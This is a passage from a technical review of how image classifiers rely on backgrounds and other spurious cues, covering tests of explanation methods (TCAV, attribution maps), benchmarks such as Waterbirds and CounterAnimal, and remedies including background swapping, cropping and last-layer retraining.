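The original scores are nearly useless here because the interval runs from 0 to 1 for four of the six concepts. This also casts doubt on TCAV's first place in Yang and Kim's ranking. Yang and Kim averaged the scores over several layers, which may have hidden the flipping.

The integrated scores are positive for every concept and baseline, so they separate the two networks correctly. Their size is much less informative because it depends on the baseline. A score of 0.75 for "dog", for example, doesn't mean that the dog accounts for 75% of the prediction. The highest scores come from the baseline that subtracts λ times the concept vector from the activations. With that baseline, ICS is the resulting fall in the predicted probability. Schrouff and colleagues set λ to 100 for the table, and they note that a small λ makes every concept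 look unimportant while a large one makes every direction look relevant.

To measure the effect of a dog in a picture, a tester still has to edit the picture, because subtracting a vector from the network's activations is not the same as removing the dog. Schrouff and colleagues found that they could change a picture almost invisibly so that its activations indicated the opposite concept, while the network's prediction stayed the same.

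### Scenes remain readable in the object classifier

The linear classifiers used to compute the concept vectors are also probes. Schrouff and colleagues tested six layers of both EfficientNet-B3 networks with three objects and three scenes.

| | Scenes readable? | Objects readable? |
|---|---|---|
| Object classifier, early layers | Yes | No |
| Object classifier, deep layers | Yes | Yes |
| Scene classifier, early layers | Yes | No |
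| Scene classifier, deep layers | Yes | No |

The early layers look alike in both networks, as expected, since they kept their ImageNet weights. The object classifier's deep layers still contained clear information about the scene, although the scene could not help it name the object. The ResNet-50s gave similar results.

As with the coloured bars, the network may not use information that a probe can read from it. TCAV's significance test can confirm that a layer encodes the concept without showing that later layers use it.

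A network can also lose information it doesn't need. In the network trained to name the bars' colour, probes for orientation scored 59, 54 and 51 in successive layers, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Information about scenes may survive in the object classifier because scenes fill most of the picture and ImageNet features already describe them well, while information about a small pasted object is easily lost.

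### Birds on sky and dogs in bamboo

BAM tests whether an explanation method highlights something irrelevant. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested the opposite case, in which the network does use the background and the method should show it. They trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs, with every bird on a sky background and every dog on a bamboo forest. On pictures of sky or bamboo forest without animals, the network still gave the matching label 97% of the time.

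They then compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with two versions of the correct map. One was a mask that gave all the weight to the background and none to the animal. The other weighted that mask by each method's own map of the background without the animal. They measured the match with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical pictures and was almost exactly 0 for random maps.

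With the weighted mask, all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98. With the plain mask, 13 scored between 0.44 and 0.70, while SmoothGrad Squared and VarGrad, two variants of SmoothGrad, scored 0.06 and 0.08. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can reveal this kind of reliance.

The evidence supports that conclusion, with some reservations. The 97% result shows that the background is enough for the network, but the animal could still have an effect. Images of birds in bamboo forests would have tested this. If the network used both the background and the animal, a map that included part of the bird would be correct but still lose points. The weighted mask also partly compares a method with itself, so a high score may only mean that adding the animal barely changed the map.

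Adebayo and colleagues tried the methods on three other faults, with worse results:

- **Wrong labels in training.** They flipped 10% of the training labels. For a given picture, the maps from a network trained on its wrong label and from one trained on its right label had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99, so the maps would hardly help anyone find the mislabelled pictures.
- **Lost weights.** They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the last layer. Maps from guided backpropagation and several related methods stayed almost the same while the upper layers were random. This agrees with the method's poor model contrast on BAM.
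- **Unfamiliar pictures.** They showed pictures of clothes to networks trained on other things, such as handwritten digits. Many of the maps looked like those of a network trained on clothes, even where the ranking of the pixels had almost nothing in common.

They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw pictures of dogs with the network's predictions and maps from one of three methods, then said, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend the network for sale.

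| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

These are median ratings. Most participants noticed that the maps for the background-reliant network did not highlight the part they expected, but their ratings varied widely and some still recommended it. They rejected the other faulty networks more firmly, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. A network that uses the background can give right answers as long as the background matches, so its predictions did not reveal the fault.

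### When nobody suspects the signal

In those tests, the researchers knew that the background was the problem and had a mask of it, but someone checking a new classifier usually has neither that knowledge nor a mask. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added one of three signals to the training pictures of a single class: a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background.

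They confirmed that the network relied on the signal by adding it to pictures the network had assigned to other classes and counting how many switched to the signal's class. They classed a network as faulty if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% did for every signal and class. This is stronger evidence than accuracy on empty backgrounds, because the signal had to override the rest of the picture.

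When the tester knew about the tag and used pictures that contained it, the attribution methods highlighted the tag, but they also did so for networks that ignored it. The table shows how closely the maps matched a mask of the tag alone.

| | Hands, network uses tag | Hands, network ignores tag | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
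| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog pictures, the maps barely distinguish the two networks, and for plain gradients the difference has the wrong sign. Some of the similarity may come from the large dark areas that such maps and masks share. A high match with the tag is evidence of reliance only if the same method gives a low match for a network that ignores the tag.

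Without the tag in the pictures, the tester has even less evidence. The faulty and normal hand networks then produced maps with a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods, so the maps did differ, but in practice a tester has only one network and no normal one to compare it with. With the blurred background, none of the attribution methods worked reliably, even when the tester knew what to look for. A heat map can mark the area a network uses, but it would highlight the same background whether the network was using the blur or the colour of the grass.

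TCAV detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when Adebayo and colleagues tested for those concepts by name. It also raised fewer false alarms than the heat maps. When they tested only the ordinary medical concepts, the scores were too similar to distinguish faulty networks from normal ones.

Finally, 200 people rated networks on the same five-point scale. The researchers warned only some of them about possible spurious signals. Besides SmoothGrad and TCAV, the researchers tested a method based on influence functions, which lists the training pictures that most affected a prediction.

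| Explanation shown | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The explanations made people somewhat more cautious about faulty networks than predictions alone did. But only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the networks, with a median rating of 2.

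The 2020 and 2022 findings are compatible. In 2020, every picture contained either sky or bamboo, which filled most of it, and the researchers compared the heat maps with a mask of the right area. Under those conditions, a heat map can support an existing suspicion. In 2022, the signal was sometimes absent from the picture, sometimes not visible as an object, and often unknown to the person looking. Composites help a tester form a suspicion, because the tester can swap the background of any classifier's pictures without first seeing a suspicious map.

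Explanations can be more useful for other tasks, such as predicting a network's answers. Schrouff and colleagues asked 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to guess whether a network would label each of 40 pictures "zebra". The participants were right 69% of the time without explanations, 65% with concept scores for the class as a whole, and 82% when they also saw concept scores for each picture. However, predicting a network's answers is easier to check than finding its faults, and the participants didn't have to discover an unknown concept.

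### Benchmarks from 2025

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, applied BAM's idea to simpler images and newer networks. They placed geometric shapes or dinosaurs on textured backgrounds, in a balanced version and an imbalanced one in which certain objects appeared more often with certain backgrounds. They trained a small convolutional network and a small vision transformer on each version, five times with different starting weights, and measured the share of the attribution that fell inside the object's outline.

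| | Convolutional, balanced | Convolutional, imbalanced | Transformer, balanced | Transformer, imbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 94% | 52% | 71% | 58% |
| Gradient times input | 96% | 50% | 71% | 58% |
| Integrated gradients | 95% | 53% | 68% | 49% |
| Test accuracy | 86% | 93% | 82% | 96% |

DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back to the pixels. For the convolutional network, all three methods clearly separate the two versions, although the imbalanced figures had standard deviations of 21 to 24 points across runs. For the transformer, the gap between the versions is only 13 to 18 points. Lee and colleagues suggest that transformers tend less to combine information from neighbouring patches, so their attributions are more spread out.

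It is also possible that the balanced transformer did use the background to some extent. The attribution shares can't show whether it did, because they are what is being tested. A removal test or background swap on the same networks would help. Until then, a tester shouldn't treat 70% inside the outline as a sign of a fault in a transformer just because a convolutional network reaches 95%.

In another part of the benchmark, Lee and colleagues avoid this uncertainty by writing the networks' weights by hand and using tables of numbers instead of pictures, so they know exactly what each input contributes. In one test, some inputs had no effect on the predicted class, so DeepLIFT should have given them a score of zero. The version in Captum, a widely used software library, had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step applied in the wrong place, and correcting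 it reduced the error to zero. An error like this would be hard to notice in a heat map of a photograph, because nobody knows the right values.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, built an intervention into the explanation method itself, for CLIP. They group a picture's patches into clusters with similar activations, such as the bird, the water and the bank. For each cluster, they block the network's attention to those patches in every layer and measure how far the match between the picture and the label's text falls. If s is the original match and sₖ is the match without cluster k, the cluster's weight is

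wₖ = (s − sₖ) / Σⱼ (s − sⱼ).

If blocking the bird lowers the match by 0.06, the water by 0.03 and the bank by 0.01, their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The blocking starts in the first layer, so information about the water cannot spread to the bird's patches beforehand.

To test the method, they replaced the highest-ranked pixels with noise step by step and tracked CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, which should fall quickly if the ranking is right. Accuracy averaged 18% over the steps, compared with 25% for the best earlier method. This is good evidence that the highlighted areas matter to CLIP, but noisy images are unlike anything in its training data, and the test has no known correct answer to check against, as BAM does.

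Agarwal and colleagues then used the method to sort CLIP's mistakes by whether the highlighted area overlapped more with the object or the background. Background-driven errors made up 9.1% of the mistakes on ImageNet and 6.7% on CounterAnimals, a set of animal photographs meant to expose reliance on the background. Confusions between similar classes, such as a jaguar and a cheetah, were much more common, at 46.6% of the mistakes on ImageNet and 60.4% on CounterAnimals.

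They also made a dataset called COVAR by taking 50 pictures from each of 33 ImageNet classes and using an image-editing model to change the surroundings in each picture to 20 different kinds, such as a beach or a kitchen. CLIP's accuracy on these 33,000 pictures was on average 23.8 points lower than on the originals. Accuracy hardly changed for some classes but fell by more than 50 points for others.

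A drop of 24 points is compatible with so few background-driven errors because the two figures measure different things. In most ordinary photographs the background suits the object, so it seldom causes a mistake, whereas moving a swan into a kitchen removes a cue that normally helps CLIP. Some of the drop may also come from the editing model, which can alter the swan as well as its surroundings. A heat map centred on the animal doesn't rule out an effect of the background either. If CLIP's scores for jaguar and cheetah are close, a little grass may decide the answer even though most of the match comes from the animal's coat.

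## What the results imply about spurious correlations in ordinary photographs

Composites show how a classifier responds when an object no longer appears with its usual background. In ordinary photographs the two mostly do appear together, so relying on the background may cause few mistakes and may even prevent some. When an animal appears in an unusual place, it may also be further away, partly hidden or in a different pose, so the background is only one possible reason for a wrong answer.

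### Animals on common and uncommon backgrounds

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a set of unedited photographs called CounterAnimal to measure how much CLIP relies on backgrounds. They took the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from the wildlife-sightings site iNaturalist, removed the poor ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then ran one small version of CLIP on the photographs, with all 1,000 ImageNet labels as possible answers, and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. Each animal's easy group contains the photographs with the background on which CLIP was most accurate, and its hard group contains those with the background on which it was least accurate. The set has 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones.

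| Animal | Easy background | Accuracy | Hard background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | Snow | 97.6% | Grass | 70.9% |
| Black swan | Water | 93.6% | Earth | 68.9% |
| Flamingo | Water | 79.7% | Sky | 55.5% |
| Vulture | Sky | 87.8% | Tree | 41.8% |
| Dung beetle | Earth | 56.9% | Hand | 17.0% |

Over the whole set, the CLIP model used to choose the groups scored 67.1% on the easy photographs and 37.0% on the hard ones, a drop of 30.2 points. Using the same model to choose the groups and measure the drop exaggerates the result. Three models of the same design, trained on other data, dropped by only 22 to 24 points. Most of the first model's extra 6 to 8 points probably come from the selection, because in two larger designs, switching from that model's training data to a bigger collection from the same source changed the drop by less than 2 points.

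Wang and colleagues chose the groups without using the other versions of CLIP, and all of those versions also did worse on the hard photographs. They conclude that CLIP models in general learn these links between animals and backgrounds. They also found that larger models had smaller drops in accuracy, but that more training data alone didn't reliably help. The next table lists versions of CLIP trained on the same data, from smallest to largest. The last column shows the error rate on the hard photographs divided by the error rate on the easy ones.

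| Model | Easy | Hard | Drop | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 points | 1.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 points | 1.9 |
| ViT-H/14 | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 points | 1.9 |
| ViT-G/14 | 86.8% | 73.3% | 13.5 points | 2.0 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 points | 1.9 |

Larger models make fewer mistakes in both groups, but mistakes remain almost twice as common on the hard backgrounds. The smaller drop may therefore come more from better recognition in general than from a weaker influence of the background.

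A drop between the groups is evidence of reliance on the background only if the animals are equally easy to recognise in both. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tested this by removing the background. They used a segmentation network to divide each photograph into objects, put the animal on plain grey, then cropped and enlarged the result. The gap between the groups should have disappeared if the background had caused all of it, but for a large CLIP model it only shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points.

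They also tested AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that receives the mask as an extra input, and its gap went from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This is weaker evidence, because the mask only marks the region to focus on, and AlphaCLIP still receives the whole picture, including the snow or the grass.

Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, ran a similar comparison with two other classifiers, a ConvNeXt (a convolutional network trained on ImageNet) and SigLIP 2 (a newer relative of CLIP). They cropped each photograph to a rectangle around the object, which leaves some background in the corners.

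| Classifier | What replaced the whole photograph | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Animal on grey, enlarged | 15.0 points | 8.5 points |
| AlphaCLIP | Whole photograph with a mask | 17.0 points | 15.2 points |
| ConvNeXt | Rectangle around the animal | 15.6 points | 11.5 points |
| SigLIP 2 | Rectangle around the animal | 9.5 points | 7.9 points |

More than half of the gap remains in every row. The reduction is not all due to the background, because cropping also enlarges the animal. When Janouskova and colleagues kept only the centre of each photograph, without locating the animal, the ConvNeXt's gap fell to 13.0 points, a reduction more than half as large as the one from the rectangles.

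The same figures fit poorly with another of Wang and colleagues' conclusions, that CounterAnimal's backgrounds have little influence on ImageNet classifiers. The ConvNeXt scored 87.3% on the easy photographs and 71.6% on the hard ones. OpenAI's large CLIP scored 85.4% and 70.3%, almost the same drop. One classifier isn't enough to overturn a trend, but this result is a reason not to treat the problem as specific to CLIP.

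Several things could explain the gap that remains after the background is removed. *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024) reports that camouflage often makes the animals in the hard group difficult even for people to find, while those in the easy group appear on white backgrounds. It also reports many duplicates and some photographs with no visible animal. Pose may matter too, since vultures usually have their wings spread in the sky but not in a tree.

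The background can also affect the results after it has been removed. If an animal blends into dead leaves, the segmentation network may cut it out badly, and any errors this causes are then attributed to the animal. So we can't cleanly attribute the 8.5 points to harder animals and the 6.5 points that disappeared to the background. Rubinstein and colleagues are right to draw the narrower conclusion that CounterAnimal's gap doesn't measure how much CLIP relies on backgrounds.

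A tester could help settle this by cutting out the vultures photographed in trees and pasting them onto the sky, then doing the reverse with the vultures photographed in flight. If accuracy depended on the background, the sky would be responsible, and if it depended on the cut-out, the bird would be. A tester could also choose photographs instead of editing them. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* assembles training sets from CounterAnimal in which each of two similar animals, such as ptarmigans and prairie chickens, appears on only one kind of background, and then tests on the reversed pairings. This confounds animal with background without leaving cut edges, but differences in pose and camouflage remain.

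### Objects as part of the scene

Composites also differ from ordinary photographs in how useful objects are for classifying scenes. In BAM, a backpack is equally likely to appear in a bedroom and a bamboo forest, so it doesn't help a classifier identify the scene. In real rooms, objects help define the scene. A bed is good evidence that a room is a bedroom, and a classifier that uses it is not making an error.

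Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, found early evidence that scene networks use objects in this way. They studied a network trained on 2.4 million photographs with 205 scene labels and no object labels. They deleted an image's segments one at a time, always choosing the segment whose removal least lowered the score for the correct scene, until the network got the scene wrong. The segments left just before that error were close to the minimum the network needed. For bedrooms, these segments included the bed in 87% of cases, but a wall in only 28% and a window in 21%. For bookstores, they included a bookcase in 96%.

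"Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs" looked for units inside a scene classifier that respond to particular objects. People viewed the 60 image regions that activated each unit most and described what the regions had in common. Many units in the last convolutional stage responded to one kind of object, including 15 that responded to buildings and six that responded to different types of lamp. The network had mostly learned to detect objects that help distinguish scenes. The number of units per object had a correlation of 0.84 with how often that object was the most informative one for a scene, but only 0.54 with how common the object was.

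A unit can respond to lamps without the network using lamps to name the room, just as a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. The deletion experiment comes closer to testing use, but it shows only that the bed is among the last pieces of evidence removed. The network might still recognise the room if only the bed were missing. Other kinds of information may also matter, since 115 of the 256 units in that stage did not detect objects.

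Huang, Usvyatsov and Schindler (2020), in *Indoor Scene Recognition in 3D*, tested how removing objects affects a network's ability to recognise rooms in three-dimensional scans. Each scan is a cloud of points with labels such as "bed" or "wall", so an object can be removed by deleting its points, without filling a hole as in a photograph. They trained the network on complete rooms, then deleted one kind of object at a time from the test rooms and measured the change in recall, the share of rooms of a given type that the network recognised.

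Deleting the beds clearly lowered recall for bedrooms, but deleting the bathtubs left recall for bathrooms unchanged. Hallways became easier to recognise without chairs, presumably because chairs made them look like other rooms. The average change was only 2 points, and few changes exceeded 5. Deleting walls or floors lowered recall for almost every type of room at least slightly, which suggests that overall shape matters.

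It is easy to read too much into the bathtub result, because a bathroom without its bathtub usually still has a toilet and a sink. If any one of these objects is enough to identify the room, deleting them one at a time will make each look unimportant. A separate comparison supports this reading. A simple classifier given only the share of points with each object label, and not their positions, still named 85.0% of the rooms correctly. Networks given only the shape of the room, without colour or object labels, reached up to 87.8%. Objects and layout each carry most of the information needed to identify a room, so a network can lose part of either and still classify the room correctly.

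The opposite test removes everything from a photograph except one object. In *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026) showed 2,392 single objects on grey backgrounds to LLaVA and InternVL, two models that answer questions about pictures, and asked which of eight scenes each object came from. LLaVA's accuracy fell from 96.2% on the full photographs to 58.6%, and InternVL's fell from 97.0% to 53.4%. Guessing would give 12.5%, so one object carries a lot of information about its scene, but much less than the whole photograph.

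Many of the wrong answers were reasonable. A lamp from a bedroom could just as well come from a living room, and when Vilas and colleagues accepted any scene in which the object occurs, LLaVA's accuracy rose to 85.5%. Guessing also does better under this rule, since a random answer is right half the time for an object found in four of the eight scenes. The models did best with objects that occur mainly in one scene, as one would expect if they use the link between object and scene sensibly.

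Even when LLaVA misnamed the object, it chose the right scene 41.8% of the time, compared with 65.6% when it named the object correctly. The material or colour of an unrecognised object may be enough to suggest a scene such as a kitchen.

The prompt told the models that the background was hidden and asked them to infer the scene, so these figures measure what a model can infer from one object, not how much that object contributes when the whole room is visible. To measure that contribution, a tester has to change one object in a full photograph, as in the scans, and preferably change several related objects together.

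### When context helps

Vilas and colleagues also asked the models to name the objects in the same photographs, with the background either intact or replaced with grey. Replacing the background raised LLaVA's score from 62% to 71% but lowered InternVL's from 91% to 76%. Whether removing the background helps therefore depends on the model as well as the picture.

Researchers disagree about whether classifiers should ignore the background. Those in favour point to failures like those on Waterbirds, where a classifier that relies on the water misclassifies landbirds pictured on it. Janouskova and colleagues argue against calling every frequent pairing of object and background spurious, because this ignores how much context contributes to recognition. For example, a person would use the desk in a photograph to infer that a blurred white shape on it is probably a keyboard.

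Multiplying the odds from the object and the background, as in the bathroom example, shows when each side is right. Suppose the background favours one label by 9 to 1. If the object is too blurred to favour either label, the background raises the chance of a right answer from 50% to 90%, provided the usual link holds. If a clear object favours its true label by 1,000 to 1, a misleading background still leaves odds of about 111 to 1 for the right answer. A classifier that weighed the evidence this way would lose little accuracy on clear objects in odd places. Real classifiers do lose accuracy on such images, so they must either give the background too much weight or get less information from the object than people do.

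*Adaptive Contextual Perception* measured both situations with COCO objects pasted onto ten colours or ten scenes. The training data linked each object to one background. One test put clear objects on other backgrounds, and the other kept each object on its usual background but degraded the object, for example with motion blur or fog. Across 170 networks for each dataset, those that did better on one test tended to do worse on the other, with correlations of −0.938 for colours and −0.877 for scenes. Methods designed to make networks ignore the background mostly lowered accuracy on the degraded objects.

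The design makes the trade-off look as sharp as possible. In the second test, every object stood on its usual background, which was not true of all the training images. A network that used only the background could therefore score 100% on that test and fail almost completely on the one with swapped backgrounds. Ordinary photographs fall in between, because a blurred object is sometimes in an unusual place too. Still, the correlations show that a ranking based only on swapped backgrounds can place networks higher for discarding useful information.

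The study's remedy adds two kinds of training image. One shows the object on a random background and is labelled with the object, which discourages the network from relying too much on the background. The other shows the background with the object blacked out and is labelled with the background, which keeps the network from ignoring the background altogether. For the scenes, accuracy rose slightly on both tests, from 35.4% to 36.8% on the swapped backgrounds and from 71.9% to 73.9% on the degraded objects. For the colours, it rose from 29.1% to 43.0% on the swapped backgrounds but fell from 95.2% to 92.0% on the degraded objects.

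Janouskova and colleagues run the network twice without changing it, once on the whole photograph and once on a crop around the object. An object detector finds the crop and scores how much it looks like an object. They multiply the network's confidence in its answer for the crop by that score, and its confidence in its answer for the whole photograph by the detector's highest score, then keep the answer with the larger product. The table covers ordinary ImageNet photographs, ObjectNet, and ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that ImageNet classifiers tend to misclassify.

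| | Whole photograph | Object crop | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet | 82.4% | 82.2% | 83.4% |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-A | 10.4% | 30.0% | 25.6% |
| ConvNeXt, ObjectNet | 25.7% | 39.3% | 37.9% |
| SigLIP 2, ImageNet | 82.1% | 77.2% | 82.4% |
| SigLIP 2, ImageNet-A | 60.9% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| SigLIP 2, ObjectNet | 60.7% | 59.4% | 64.0% |

These figures allow a rough estimate of when to crop. If cropping costs g points on ordinary photographs and gains h points on difficult ones, it pays when the share of difficult photographs is above

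g / (g + h).

The threshold is 0.6% for the ConvNeXt (g = 0.12 and h = 19.63 on ImageNet-A) and 57% for SigLIP 2 (g = 4.97 and h = 3.70). Cropping should nearly always be used with the ConvNeXt, but seldom with SigLIP 2 unless both answers can be combined. Some of the gain comes from enlarging the object and leaving out its neighbours, but a user who only wants better answers needn't separate those effects.

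Some backgrounds provide real evidence about the object. Species of fungus grow in particular habitats, and cropping to the mushroom lowered accuracy on a large fungus collection from 47.6% to 45.0% for a ConvNeXt trained on crops, and from 18.6% to 13.6% for a model built for biology. On Spawrious, a set of generated dog images whose backgrounds change between training and testing, a ConvNeXt trained on crops scored 94.3%, compared with 37.9% for one trained on whole pictures. Combining the two gave 83.0%, so access to the misleading context still lowered accuracy by 11 points.

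### Training on swapped backgrounds

The most direct way to reduce a classifier's reliance on spurious correlations is to train it on the same kind of altered images used to test it. Roder and Schweighofer's AutoBackSwap method automates this.

1. Divide a few hundred training pictures into a coarse grid and mark by hand which squares contain the object. For Waterbirds they marked 287 pictures.
2. Train a small network on these grids and use it to find the object in every other picture.
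3. Cut out the objects and fill the holes with an inpainting network.
4. During training, paste each object onto a randomly chosen background, changing its size, position and angle.

AutoBackSwap creates exceptions to the usual pairing of object and background, so the training data doesn't need to contain any. Roder and Schweighofer removed every bird with a mismatched background from the Waterbirds training set and reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.2%, compared with 33.4% for ordinary training. An older method that also makes new pictures, using exact masks for the whole training set, reached 79.1%. On a new set of generated images of vehicles, such as sedans and pickup trucks, in different surroundings, worst-group accuracy was 9.5% with ordinary training and 87.2% with AutoBackSwap.

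The quality of the filling hardly matters. Filling with the picture's average colour instead of using the inpainting network lowered accuracy by only about 2 points. The masks matter more. Marking too many squares as bird had little effect, but marking too few lowered accuracy sharply, because parts of the bird then stay in the "background" and the resulting image shows a landbird pasted in front of part of a waterbird.

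All of these tests use composites or generated pictures. AutoBackSwap's result on Waterbirds may be partly due to familiarity with pasted birds, which it also uses in training. The generated dogs and vehicles are better evidence because they have no cut edges. On five of the six versions of Spawrious, AutoBackSwap raised worst-group accuracy by about 10 to 38 points over ordinary training, and on the easiest version it made no difference. None of the three datasets tests ordinary photographs or blurred objects on their usual backgrounds. *Noise or Signal* found that similar training lowered accuracy on the original photographs, so a tester should check for that drop before adopting the method.

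### Cutting out the object first

Another remedy, which needs no retraining, is to remove the background from each picture before classifying it. Rubinstein and colleagues did this for CLIP, using the same segmentation network as for CounterAnimal. The network divides a picture into many segments, and the difficulty is choosing the right one. They tried one method that uses how certain five CLIP models are about each segment, and another that chooses the segment for which the classifier gives the true label the highest probability. The second method can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the true label.

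| | Whole picture | Segment chosen by certainty | Segment chosen with the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 83.6% | 86.8% | 96.0% |
| UrbanCars, worst group | 87.2% | 95.2% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet-9, random-class backgrounds | 91.9% | 88.6% | 95.2% |

Rubinstein and colleagues present the last column as an estimate of what perfect selection might achieve, and they argue that it comes close to using the true object mask. The estimate could still be too high when there are only two labels. If the classifier couldn't recognise the bird, and each of a picture's five segments favoured either label at random, at least one segment would favour the true label 97% of the time, so the rule would usually find a "correct" segment.

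The middle column shows the results a user could get. Accuracy rose on two sets but fell by 3.3 points on ImageNet-9, evidently because the method chose the wrong segment too often. For CounterAnimal, how the segment was chosen hardly mattered, since the gap was 8.8 points without the true label and 8.5 with it.

### Retraining the last layer

A network that gives wrong answers because of the background may still have learned to recognise the object. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained ResNet-50s on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how bird type was linked to background. They then measured worst-group accuracy on whole pictures and on birds against a grey background.

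| Training pictures with a matching background | Whole pictures | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| No backgrounds, only grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without any birds on mismatched backgrounds recognised birds on grey almost as well as the one trained on balanced data. It had still learned about birds, but the background had become a second, competing piece of evidence. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a picture's logits were close to the sum of the logits for its bird and those for its background. If a waterbird adds 3 to the "waterbird" logit's lead over the "landbird" logit and a forest subtracts 4, the network predicts "landbird", though it would classify the same bird correctly on grey.

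The bottom row is a reason not to attribute every failure to a learned correlation. The network in that row was trained on images without backgrounds, so it could not have learned to associate water with waterbirds during fine-tuning, yet it scored only 75.2% on whole pictures. Either unfamiliar clutter lowered its accuracy or it kept an association from ImageNet.

Kirichenko and colleagues' remedy, deep feature reweighting, replaces only the last layer of the trained network, which takes minutes to compute. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) explains that fitting the new layer requires a small balanced set of pictures. The background doesn't predict the label in that set, so the new layer gives the background less weight. In the example above, cutting the forest's contribution from 4 units to 1 corrects the answer.

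In later tests by Roder and Schweighofer, the method raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 90.7%. When they removed all mismatched birds, it scored 15.1%, below the 33.4% from ordinary training. The earlier result for birds on grey backgrounds suggests that the network probably still recognised the birds, but the new layer had no pictures from which to learn which activations to use. The method therefore saves computing time but still requires finding counterexamples.

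Retraining the last layer also can't recover information that earlier layers have discarded. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with pictures that had an easy handwritten digit in the top half and a harder image, which determined the label, in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the label and the bottom half showed a car or a truck, they could not recover the bottom half well from the last layer. They could when the digit didn't match the label in at least 1% of the pictures, or when the bottom image was easier. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, retrained the classifier on selected features from every layer and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. Retraining the last layer is often a good approach, but that layer doesn't always hold everything the network learned.

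### Whether benchmarks agree

Much of the evidence for these remedies comes from Waterbirds, and a method that does well there may do badly elsewhere. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published results for 22 training methods. Deep feature reweighting was the best on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. Across all the methods, worst-group accuracies on the two datasets were negatively correlated. In Bell and colleagues' own runs, a different method came first on Waterbirds, so the best method can change even on one dataset.

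They suspected that the benchmarks are difficult for different reasons. To measure this, they trained one network in the ordinary way and another with extra weight on rare combinations of label and attribute, then compared the probabilities that the two gave to the correct labels in the worst group:

K = log (probability from the reweighted network / probability from the ordinary network).

K is high when discouraging the network from using the link helps a lot, which means the link is a main source of difficulty, and zero when it makes no difference. Waterbirds and a copy of it with city and country backgrounds both have a K of 1.32. CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, has 2.39. NICO++ has −0.47, so reweighting made the network worse on its hardest group, and there is little reliance on a spurious link for a method to correct.

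Bell and colleagues set three conditions for a benchmark: ordinary training should do clearly worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should agree most with other benchmarks that have a similar K. Waterbirds and CelebA meet these conditions. A benchmark of ImageNet-9 photographs meets none of them, with a standard deviation of only 0.65 points between groups and 2.2 points between methods. Bell and colleagues say this benchmark uses the original ImageNet-9 photographs, so their criticism doesn't necessarily apply to the gap between same-class and random-class backgrounds, which can only be measured with the pasted versions.

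They recommend that a user with a new dataset compute its K and choose the method that did best on the benchmark with the nearest value. In their trials, this gave the best or joint-best result on five of eight datasets, but on those five it beat the usual choice, the method with the best average over all benchmarks, by at most 2.2 points. On another dataset it was 3.6 points worse. The advice is reasonable, but it doesn't replace testing several methods on the user's own pictures. Computing K also requires background labels.

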